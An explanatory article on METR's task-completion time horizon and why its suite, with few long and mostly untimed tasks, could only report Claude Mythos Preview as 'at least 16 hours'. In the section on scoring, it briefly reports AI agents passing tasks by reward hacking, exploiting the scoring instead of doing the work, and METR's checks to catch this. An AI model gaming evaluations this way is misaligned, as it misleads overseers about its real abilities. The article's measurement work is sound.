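# Why METR's task suite could no longer measure Claude Mythos Preview

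## What METR reported about Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous their abilities might be. It split off from another AI safety organisation in 2023 and has about 30 staff. Most of its money comes from private philanthropies, according to The Indian Express. The large AI companies give it free computing credits, but no cash, in exchange for help testing their models. Outside its field, METR is known mainly for one chart, which plots AI models by release date against a quantity called the time horizon. The points have risen in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. The time horizon doubled about every seven months in the chart's first years, and more recently every three or four months. AI researchers and Wall Street investors study each new point.

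On 8 May 2026, METR added a point to its chart for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, and put a warning on the chart's upper end. The result was so close to the top of METR's range of tasks that METR published it as "at least 16 hours" rather than an exact value.

### What a time horizon measures

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR web page that carries the chart, defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes to do it, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed at a stated rate. (An agent is a model together with the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step.) The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. To find them, METR runs every model on the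 same fixed collection of tasks, its task suite, and fits a curve of success against task length.

METR mostly determines task lengths by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to do the tasks as fast as they can. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives two examples. Training a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, takes a person about 45 minutes. Training an image model that holds up against pictures altered to fool it takes about four hours. METR expects an agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours to succeed about half the time on four-hour tasks and more often on 45-minute tasks.

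METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the measure and found that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will complete it. Task length can therefore serve as a measure of difficulty, and models of very different ability can be compared on one scale. The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about four minutes, and o1, the company's first "reasoning model", at about 40 minutes.

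METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. METR rejects the reading, which is common, that it shows how long an AI can work on its own. The Indian Express introduces the chart in roughly this way, as an answer to how long agents can keep going before they get stuck. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they can often write in one go the code that a person would build up by trial and error. An agent with a 16-hour time horizon might finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in a few hours, and its time horizon would be the same if it took two days. METR also counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

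The other common mistake is to read the time horizon as a share of the economy, as if an eight-hour figure meant that an AI could do anyone's day of work. METR's tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, unlike the work in most jobs. The human times are also those of someone new to the project, closer to a freelance contractor than to an employee who already knows the code. METR (2026) reported in a January note on the measure's limits that time horizons were 40 to 100 times lower for computer use that depends on reading the screen than for software tasks. It also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making actual coffee at about two minutes.

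Even within software, a model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a time horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest. A measured time horizon therefore depends a good deal on which tasks of a given length are in the suite. The effects of task selection tend to even out when there are dozens of tasks at that length, but may not when there are only a handful.

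METR's warning in May concerned only the top of the scale. Some critics think the measure is unsound for tasks of any length. The AI researcher Nathan Witkin argued in January 2026 that its methodological problems leave it a "hair's breadth" from useless.

### The statement of 8 May

METR tested the early version of Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026. The two-month delay before publication is not unusual. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR warns that its results can come out well after a measurement begins.

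METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon to be at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It described this result as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR called measurements in this range "unstable and less meaningful than at ranges with better task coverage" and added a notice to the chart: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

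"At least 16 hours" cannot be a statistical lower bound, because METR's interval starts at 8.5 hours. It probably means that METR's central estimate was above 16 hours, and that METR doesn't trust its central estimates beyond that point enough to state them. The upper end of the interval, 55 hours, is far longer than any task METR gave the model, since no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

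The time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve crosses a 50% success rate. The fit can produce an exact-looking number for Mythos Preview even if the suite has too few tasks near that length to estimate it with confidence. The Decoder reports that METR does not offer precise estimates for models above the 16-hour threshold, so quoting a single exact figure for Mythos Preview overstates the precision of METR's result.

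METR said that the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, but could not support precise comparisons or extrapolation from results in this range. A large jump in ability would therefore still show up, but METR could not say whether the new model's time horizon was two or four times the old one's. This is a serious limitation because people read the time-horizon chart mainly for its slope.

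### The warnings before May

METR had been running short of long tasks for some time. When it added Claude Opus 4.5 to the chart in December 2025, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the January note, one of the original paper's main authors said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, but the author explained that these were getting worse "as our benchmark begins to saturate".

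A week later METR (2026) released a larger suite (TH1.1), which had 228 tasks, up from 170 in the original suite of March 2025 (TH1). The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the intervals for recent models narrowed, which eased the measurement problem for about three weeks.

On 20 February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the enlarged suite. In an interview that Lee quotes, METR's Joel Becker recalled the original estimate of its time horizon as about 14 and a half hours. On 3 March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the results of the strongest models. In a post later that month on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) said the correction had lowered recent 50% time horizons by up to 20%, and gave Opus 4.6 as 11 hours 59 minutes. Most people now quote this estimate as 12 hours.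 Its interval is roughly 5 to 66 hours.

| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (on TH1) | 19 December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (on TH1.1, as corrected in March) | 20 February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (on TH1.1) | 8 May 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

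METR's researchers cautioned against relying on the Opus 4.6 result. David Rein, a co-author of the original paper, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Becker told Sky News that METR was "increasingly nervous" about the measurements it was publishing and that the wide interval reflected real uncertainty. Coast FM carried the report on 25 February as *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026).

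Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours was about double that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. But the Opus 4.6 interval ran from 5 hours, slightly below the GPT-5.2 estimate, to about eleven times that estimate. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact. That may be a little too pessimistic about the ranking of the two models. Different models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, which, according to the January note, makes comparisons between models somewhat more certain than the separate intervals suggest. This does much less to reduce the uncertainty about how far apart two models are.

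The same caution applies to Mythos Preview. Its interval lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6 and is proportionally much narrower, with a top about six and a half times the bottom, compared with thirteen times for Opus 4.6. This does not show that the May measurement is better, and METR declined to state that measurement exactly. METR builds its intervals by resampling at random from the tasks it already has, so they can't account for the long tasks that are missing.

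Press accounts often describe the suite as saturated, meaning that it had too few hard tasks to show how capable a model is above a certain level. METR had used the word too, but only for a process still under way. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, calls the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" and says that the method will need longer tasks to work for stronger models. At the start of its March post, METR observed that results become more sensitive to choices of analysis as the suite "saturates". In May, METR referred instead to the upper end of what it could measure, and the word appears neither in the notice on the chart nor in the sentences that The Decoder quotes from the statement. This wording is consistent with METR's claim that the suite could still pick out a much stronger model. The suite was saturated, however, for measuring exact time horizons above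 16 hours.

People who judge AI risk need to know where a model's abilities stop, because one common argument for a model's safety is that it is too weak to do great harm. A test cannot support that argument once the model reaches the test's ceiling. In March, METR (2026) used Opus 4.6's time horizon as evidence when it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued, among other things, that the model had limits in carrying out complex long-term plans. METR said in May that it was working on longer tasks, and it reported results from them on 20 November 2026 in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026).

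## How a time horizon is calculated from task results

METR calculates a time horizon from a list of passes and failures, one for each attempt that an AI agent makes at a task. It fits a curve to the list and reads the time horizon, in hours, off the curve. METR's staff have to decide which attempts count, how much weight each task gets and what shape the curve may take, and these choices can change a strong model's result by hours.

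### Running and scoring the tasks

METR first sets up access to the model and tries to understand how it behaves. It then runs the model on a small set of development tasks, separate from the main suite, and uses the results to choose a scaffold, the software that lets the model act as an agent. The options include Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, and ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. METR also fixes spurious failures at this stage. Tuning on the main suite would risk fitting the scaffold to the tasks used to measure the model.

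The software used to run the evaluations makes some difference to the result. In January 2026 METR moved from Vivaria, its in-house software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and compared five models on the original suite under both. GPT-4o's time horizon dropped from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Each model's new estimate fell within its old confidence interval, and only GPT-4o and o3 had scores that differed by more than chance would easily explain. On the enlarged suite, the three models that METR tested under both frameworks gave almost the same results under each.

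After choosing the scaffold, METR runs the agent six independent times on each task in the main suite. The original paper used eight runs. In each run, the agent works until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A program then scores the result.

Fitting the curve requires each result to be a pass or a fail, but some tasks are scored on a sliding scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the method, sets a pass mark for each of these tasks at a human level of performance. For HCAST, which supplies most of the suite, the pass mark is the target score that the human testers were also trying to reach. For RE-Bench, a handful of machine learning research problems, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

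METR reviews the program's scores and may change them. An agent may have passed by reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and an undetected reward hack makes the time horizon too long. METR searches for such runs with keywords, with language models and by hand. Several human reviewers then check the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores. METR also checks whether the model had a large enough token budget, because too small a budget makes the time horizon too short.

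### Fitting the curve

For each task, METR now has the share of runs that the agent passed and the task's length in human working time. The length is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded, or an estimate where METR has no usable times.

Many tasks in the suite are closely related, and an agent that can do one can often do the others. METR groups the tasks into about 80 families of one to 20 tasks and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a task on its own, rather than 16 times.

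The curve itself is a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks of length t. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p(t) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other unknown, β, is the steepness of the curve, or how quickly success falls off with each doubling of task length. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms. Multiplying its β by 0.69 gives the β used here.)

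METR chooses the values of h and β that make the agent's actual results most probable. To do this, it maximises the sum, over all tasks, of w × (S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)), where w is the task's weight and S is the share of runs that the agent passed. It fits h and β separately for each AI model.

Suppose a model has h = 16 hours and β = 0.69. These values are illustrative, not METR's fit for Mythos Preview. Because 0.69 is almost exactly the natural logarithm of 2, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. The odds are even at 16 hours, two to one at eight hours, four to one (an 80% success rate) at four hours, and 16 to one (94%) at one hour. At 64 hours, they are one to four (20%).

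The same formula gives the 80% time horizon. Setting p(t) to 0.8 makes the exponential term equal to one quarter, so

β(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln 4

and therefore

80% time horizon = h · 2^(−ln 4/β)

In the illustration, ln 4 divided by β is 2, and the 80% time horizon is two halvings below 16 hours, at four hours.

Real curves are mostly flatter than this one. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% time horizons, which corresponds to a β of 0.69 to 0.54. Claude Opus 4.6 has a much flatter curve. In METR's March post, its 80% time horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% time horizon of 12 hours, so its β is about 0.41.

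| Task length | Success rate in the illustration (h = 16 hours, β = 0.69) | Success rate on METR's curve for Opus 4.6 (h ≈ 12 hours, β ≈ 0.41) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 66% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 46% |
| 64 hours | 20% | 27% |

On these curves, Opus 4.6 does worse than the imaginary model on one-hour tasks and better on 64-hour tasks, even though its 50% time horizon is shorter. Both values in the last row are extrapolated well beyond the suite's longest tasks.

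The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the results closely everywhere, and results at one end affect the fit at the other. METR's January note pointed out that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% time horizon, because its extra successes flatten the whole curve. The 50% time horizon can also disagree with the results on tasks close to that length. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours but had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, because its failures on every task between two and four hours pulled the curve down.

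METR's logistic curve seems best treated as a convenient summary of results, since nothing about how AI agents work requires a curve of that shape. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which treats the logistic curve this way, applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems and compared the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves gave similar model rankings and similar time horizons.

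### What 50% means across tasks

A 50% success rate does not mean an even chance on every task. GPT-5, for instance, was consistent, for better or worse, on about two thirds of the tasks near its own time horizon. (METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 comes from the original suite. The enlarged suite put it at 3 hours 34 minutes.)

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, give a more exact definition in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They define p(t) as the chance that an AI passes a single run of a task drawn at random from those that take people a time t. A rate of 50% therefore reflects chance in both which task is drawn and how the run goes.

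For most AIs, whether a run succeeds depends more on the particular task than on chance differences between runs. In METR's data on 26 AIs, Nguyen and Fithian found that all the runs of a task by the same AI had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, each with the success rate that the curve gives, the figure would have been about 60%. So an agent that fails a task at its 50% time horizon probably has a less than even chance of succeeding on a second try. METR also learns much less about a model by rerunning a task than by running a new one.

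To calculate a confidence interval for a time horizon, METR draws a random sample of task families from the suite, allowing repeats, then samples tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It then recalculates the weights, refits the curve and records the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The 95% interval is the range left after dropping the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. A model whose time horizon depends on a few families will get a wide interval, because many of the samples leave those families out.

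The resampling accounts for chance variation in which tasks are included and how the runs turn out, but it always uses a logistic curve and treats the recorded task lengths as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times behind those lengths makes the intervals 14% wider.

### The mistake corrected in March 2026

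Until 3 March 2026, METR's software looked for the curve that made the results most probable, but it also subtracted a penalty equal to the square of β. Such penalties, known as regularisation, are a standard way to avoid fitting noise. METR set this one strong enough to affect the results, and because it grew with steepness, every curve came out slightly too flat.

A flatter curve makes the 50% time horizon too long for strong models and too short for weak ones. Most of the suite's tasks are shorter than a strong model's time horizon, so its curve is fitted mainly to results with high success rates. A flatter curve through those results falls to 50% at too long a task length. A weak model's results are mostly on tasks longer than its time horizon, where success rates are low, and a flatter curve through them reaches 50% at too short a task length. The 80% time horizons were generally too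 short for both strong and weak models.

METR fixed the mistake by making the penalty 10,000 times weaker relative to the data, so the penalty now has no practical effect. Recent models' 50% time horizons fell by up to 20%. Older models' 50% horizons changed less, although some of their 80% horizons changed more.

The corrected curves may still be too flat. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. In METR's calculation, one failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts as heavily against a curve as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. A few careless errors on short tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve.

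METR tested how much this matters by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The 50% figure is therefore hard to read as a plain measure of ability, since it can fall when a model makes fewer mistakes.

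In the same post, METR tried 11 other ways of fitting the results, including curves that allow more failures on easy tasks and curves with no fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% time horizon and about 2 in the 80% time horizon. Most gave recent models a 50% time horizon that was lower than the standard method's, by up to 35%.

METR compared methods by hiding one task family at a time and testing how well each fit predicted the hidden results. A logistic curve with a single steepness shared by all the models predicted best. METR's figures imply that this curve gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, compared with 12 hours on the standard curve. Both curves give it a success rate of about 65% on four-hour tasks, but on 16-hour tasks the standard curve gives 46% and the shared-steepness curve about 37%. Both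 time horizon estimates fall well inside METR's published interval for the model, which gives some support to the interval but little to the 12-hour figure.

### Does difficulty rise evenly with the logarithm of time?

A logistic curve of this kind assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount, whether each model has its own steepness or all models share one. Under this assumption, going from one minute to two adds as much difficulty as going from eight hours to 16.

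This is roughly true across the whole suite. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in how often models passed a task. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from AI results using item-response theory, a method used in many standardised exams to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. When it compared these estimates with human times on a logarithmic scale, a straight line explained 81% of the variation.

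METR's tasks take from about a second to 30 hours, a range of almost 17 doublings. A line can fit that range well overall and still be wrong for three or four doublings in the middle. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed one irregularity, a jump in success rates at about one minute, where the suite switches from one collection of tasks to another.

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian reported a reanalysis of all 228 tasks and 26 AIs to look for such irregularities. They started from the shared-steepness curve and replaced the straight line in log time with a monotone spline, a flexible curve that never turns downwards. The spline converts human time to difficulty, and they fitted a single one to the data for all the AIs.

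Their second statistical model adds item-response theory. Each task has a hidden difficulty, made up of the spline's value for its length, an adjustment for its family and an adjustment specific to the task. Two tasks that both take people an hour can therefore differ in difficulty. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs of one task to agree, so six identical results are not counted as six independent pieces of evidence.

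To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their models did better than the baseline on all 12 measures of prediction quality. The improvement is clearest when all the AIs are pooled, because the margin of error for most individual AIs is too wide to show a difference.

The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AIs, so raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. The estimates changed most for six AIs with time horizons between two and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of those estimates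 moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

METR had also tried splines, but they did no better than the simpler curve. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate spline to each AI. Pooling the AIs' results provides far more data for estimating the shape of a single shared spline.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis does not challenge the exponential trend in METR's chart, and an odd coincidence in their results partly supports it. Their second model gives every AI an ability score without converting task difficulty back into human time. After rescaling, those scores match METR's published time horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

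For the strongest AIs, the straight-line fit and the two new ones are nearly the same, so the flat stretch is no reason to revise the estimate for Mythos Preview. But the spline is based on tasks of up to 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the same line should continue for longer tasks.

If tasks of 30 hours and 120 hours were about equally hard for AIs, a small gain in ability could raise a model's time horizon from 30 hours to 120, which the chart would show as two doublings. If difficulty instead rose steeply past 30 hours, a large gain in ability might barely raise the time horizon. Checks that assume a straight line would not reveal either pattern. Nguyen and Fithian recommend that anyone building a suite with longer tasks plot each task's estimated difficulty against its human time and read the new time horizons alongside that plot.

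## How many long tasks the suite held, and how their lengths were known

Estimates of long time horizons depend on the suite's long tasks and on how well METR knows their lengths. METR tested Mythos Preview on the enlarged suite, TH1.1. Most of the long tasks in TH1.1 had no human baseline, which is METR's term for a successful timed attempt by a person (a "baseliner"), and METR had estimated their lengths instead.

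### The three sources of tasks

The suite combines three collections. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) consists of single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote them because all of its longer tasks were too hard for early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. Its tasks take from about a minute (looking up a fact on Wikipedia) to 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a program that tests trading strategies for a graphics processor, so that the program runs 30 times faster.

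RE-Bench consists of open-ended research problems in machine learning. In one, the entries in a language model's input layer are in the wrong order, and the task is to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible. METR sets the length of every RE-Bench task at eight hours, so all longer tasks come from HCAST.

| | TH1 (March 2025) | TH1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA tasks (1 to 30 seconds) | 66 | 66 |
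| HCAST tasks (1 minute to 30 hours) | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench tasks (8 hours) | 7 | 5 |
| **All tasks** | **170** | **228** |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more with a human baseline | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks of 16 hours or more | – | 5 |

Almost 30% of the tasks in TH1.1 take a person half a minute or less, and five tasks, about 2%, take 16 hours or more. Those five all take between 16 and 30 hours, a range of less than one doubling.

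### What METR changed in January 2026

METR added 73 HCAST tasks to the suite that it had left out of the original paper but that had since passed its quality checks. It removed 15 tasks, and the totals for each source imply that 13 were from HCAST and two from RE-Bench. It also revised 53 tasks, changing only the definition of 27, only the human time of 13, and both for the other 13. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or a weakness that made reward hacking easy.

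The additional long tasks made estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The new suite also changed the estimates themselves. The time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time for models released since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the suite without rigid criteria for selecting tasks.

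The number of long tasks more than doubled, but the number of them with a human baseline fell from six to five. The increase therefore came entirely from tasks whose lengths METR had estimated.

### How METR timed people

On HCAST, human baseliners work in the same software environment as the AI agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful attempts out of about 460 to set task lengths for the original suite. METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks in a web app that timed them to within about a second.

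For each HCAST task with successful baselines, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person takes four hours and another takes 16, the geometric mean is eight hours, while the ordinary average is ten. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because baseline times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and because it predicts the models' success better. In its January note, METR estimated that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer.

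Counting only successes is harder to defend for long tasks. Someone who works on a task for seven hours and gives up has no effect on its recorded length. Kwa and colleagues excluded failures because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI. Some lacked the right expertise, and others seemed to get bored or be interrupted. The pay scheme also gave people a reason to guess or give up early and move on to a task that was likely to pay more. But if the slower people give up and the faster ones finish, the recorded length is too short. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be largest on the longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

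The baseliners failed often enough that their own time horizon, calculated by the method Kwa and colleagues use for AI models, was about an hour and a half, although METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low, for the reasons above.

According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a blog post by abstractapplic (2025), baseliners mostly had to stop at about eight hours, which adds to the bias. A task that takes people anywhere from one to 100 hours would get about the same baseline as one that takes them from one to ten, because only the quick attempts at the first task would finish in time.

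The baseliners' lack of context has the opposite effect, and METR thinks its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would need. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors attempt a few real issues from one of METR's code repositories, and the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One bug took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. AI agents did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. This gives some support for measuring tasks by how long a newcomer takes, but the evidence comes from only five issues and three fairly early models.

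### The long tasks that nobody timed

Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, about 66, have lengths estimated by experts because METR had no usable human times for them. These estimates cover 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only about one in five of the shorter tasks.

The five long tasks with baselines are probably the five RE-Bench tasks, since METR has human results for those and the numbers match. If so, their length of eight hours is a time limit rather than a real measurement, because METR gave people eight hours on each problem and asked for the best score they could get. METR would also have had no baseline for any task longer than eight hours, including the five of 16 hours or more.

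METR's researchers could estimate a task's length from the time someone took while checking that it worked, the baselines for similar tasks, or an expert's opinion. abstractapplic's account of one long task suggests how rough these estimates could be. No baseliner completed the task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester abstractapplic had recruited, and it paid both of them more if the number was higher. abstractapplic vouches for the tester's honesty but is uneasy about the incentive. METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, which can't both be right. METR may have corrected this in January 2026, when it changed the human times of 26 tasks.

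*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) compared METR's estimates of task length with baselines on tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of about three for a single baseline. A task that METR estimates at 16 hours could therefore easily take anywhere from four to 64 hours. The error may be larger for the longest tasks, because the comparison could only include tasks that a baseliner had finished.

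The longest tasks are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. If METR's errors are random, some tasks will look longer than they are and others shorter, and the tasks with the highest estimates will include more than their share of the first kind. METR tried two ways of finding out how much this matters:

- It lowered every length above eight hours to eight. The 50% time horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so they didn't depend on a few wildly exaggerated lengths.
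- It added extra random error to the lengths, recorded how the time horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to lengths with no error. This reduced Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

METR treats the reduction in the second result as a rough guide because the effect of adding error varied widely. Adding error clearly lengthened Opus 4.6's time horizon on average, but with as much extra error as the task lengths already contain, the time horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled.

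These errors mattered less when models were weaker. In 2025, abstractapplic repeated METR's analysis without the estimated tasks and got almost the same trend. This was probably because most of those tasks were too hard for any AI, and a failure affects the fitted curve about the same whether the task takes 10 hours or 20. abstractapplic warned that this might not hold for the next year's agents. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and a task's length affects a model's time horizon much more when the model can sometimes solve it.

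### Carrying the uncertainty through to the results

A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, published on 29 November 2026, carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans through to the time horizons and the doubling time. This made METR's confidence intervals 14% wider, a small increase given how wide they already were. An earlier reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, had treated the human times as known because its author lacked some of the raw data, and had warned that the omission "could be a big deal".

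Two other changes had larger effects. Time horizons rose by 28 to 47% when ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, while METR's correction for random error reduced Opus 4.6's time horizon by roughly as much. It's therefore hard to say whether the published time horizons are too long or too short.

ErnestScribbler also considered a systematic error, in which METR's baseliners as a group are faster or slower than the people one has in mind. An error as large as the typical spread between individuals would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour time horizon could then be anywhere from about 7 to 37 hours, before allowing for the uncertainty added by the small number of long tasks.

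The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor also multiplies every model's time horizon by that factor. On a logarithmic chart, all the points shift together and the slope stays the same.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger baseliners may have taken the harder tasks, which could cause such an error. The long tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, and METR would be underestimating the rate of progress. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

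### The objection to the baseliners

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's sample of people is far too small and unrepresentative to show how long software tasks take. The HCAST team recruited its 140 baseliners mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees. Witkin calculates that the 286 successful attempts come to about three per HCAST task in the original suite, many of them by the same people. METR also paid by the hour, so people earned more if they worked slowly.

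METR also offered bonuses for speed, which weakens the complaint about pay. By Witkin's own account, the bonus for succeeding was half the baseliner's hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task, and the bonus for being the fastest was the full rate multiplied by that time. On a task that took people eight hours on average, someone on $100 an hour could earn another $100 by working an hour longer, but might lose an $800 bonus. The incentive to give up early, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, seems more worrying.

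Witkin is right that METR's baseliners are not a random sample of software engineers. In its January note, which does not mention Witkin, METR accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners, and that different conventions for human times could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. METR argues that because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, even an error that grew with task length would have little effect on the long-run doubling time. METR had also found that adding random error to the baselines barely changed its results.

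This seems a good answer for the trend since 2019, but it doesn't help much with a single model's time horizon. The problem is also worse than Witkin describes for the tasks that matter most for measuring Mythos Preview, since most of them have no successful baseline. The January note credits METR researcher Tom Cunningham with a related concern about the recent trend. If METR has systematically over- or underestimated the lengths of its long tasks, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

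## What happens to the estimate when a model passes most of the longest tasks

Even if METR knew the exact length of every task, it would have trouble measuring a model that passes most of the long ones. A pass on a 20-hour task is evidence that a model's time horizon is not much shorter than 20 hours, and a failure is evidence that it is not much longer. METR needs both kinds of evidence, so Lee stresses that METR's suite must mix tasks a model can solve with tasks it can't. As models improve, they fail fewer of the long tasks, so METR has less evidence against very long time horizons.

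### Five tasks of 20 hours

Suppose a suite has five 20-hour tasks, and an agent tries each one once and passes three. The natural estimate of its success rate is 60%, but with only five results, the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%.

Converting these rates into time horizons requires a curve. With β = 0.69, the steepness in the earlier illustration, METR's formula makes the time horizon equal to the task length multiplied by the odds of success. At the bottom of the interval, the odds are about 0.17 to one and the time horizon is 3.4 hours. At the top, the odds are about 18 to one and the time horizon is 360 hours. Three passes in five are therefore compatible with a hundredfold range of time horizons, the top of which is 12 times the length of METR's longest task.

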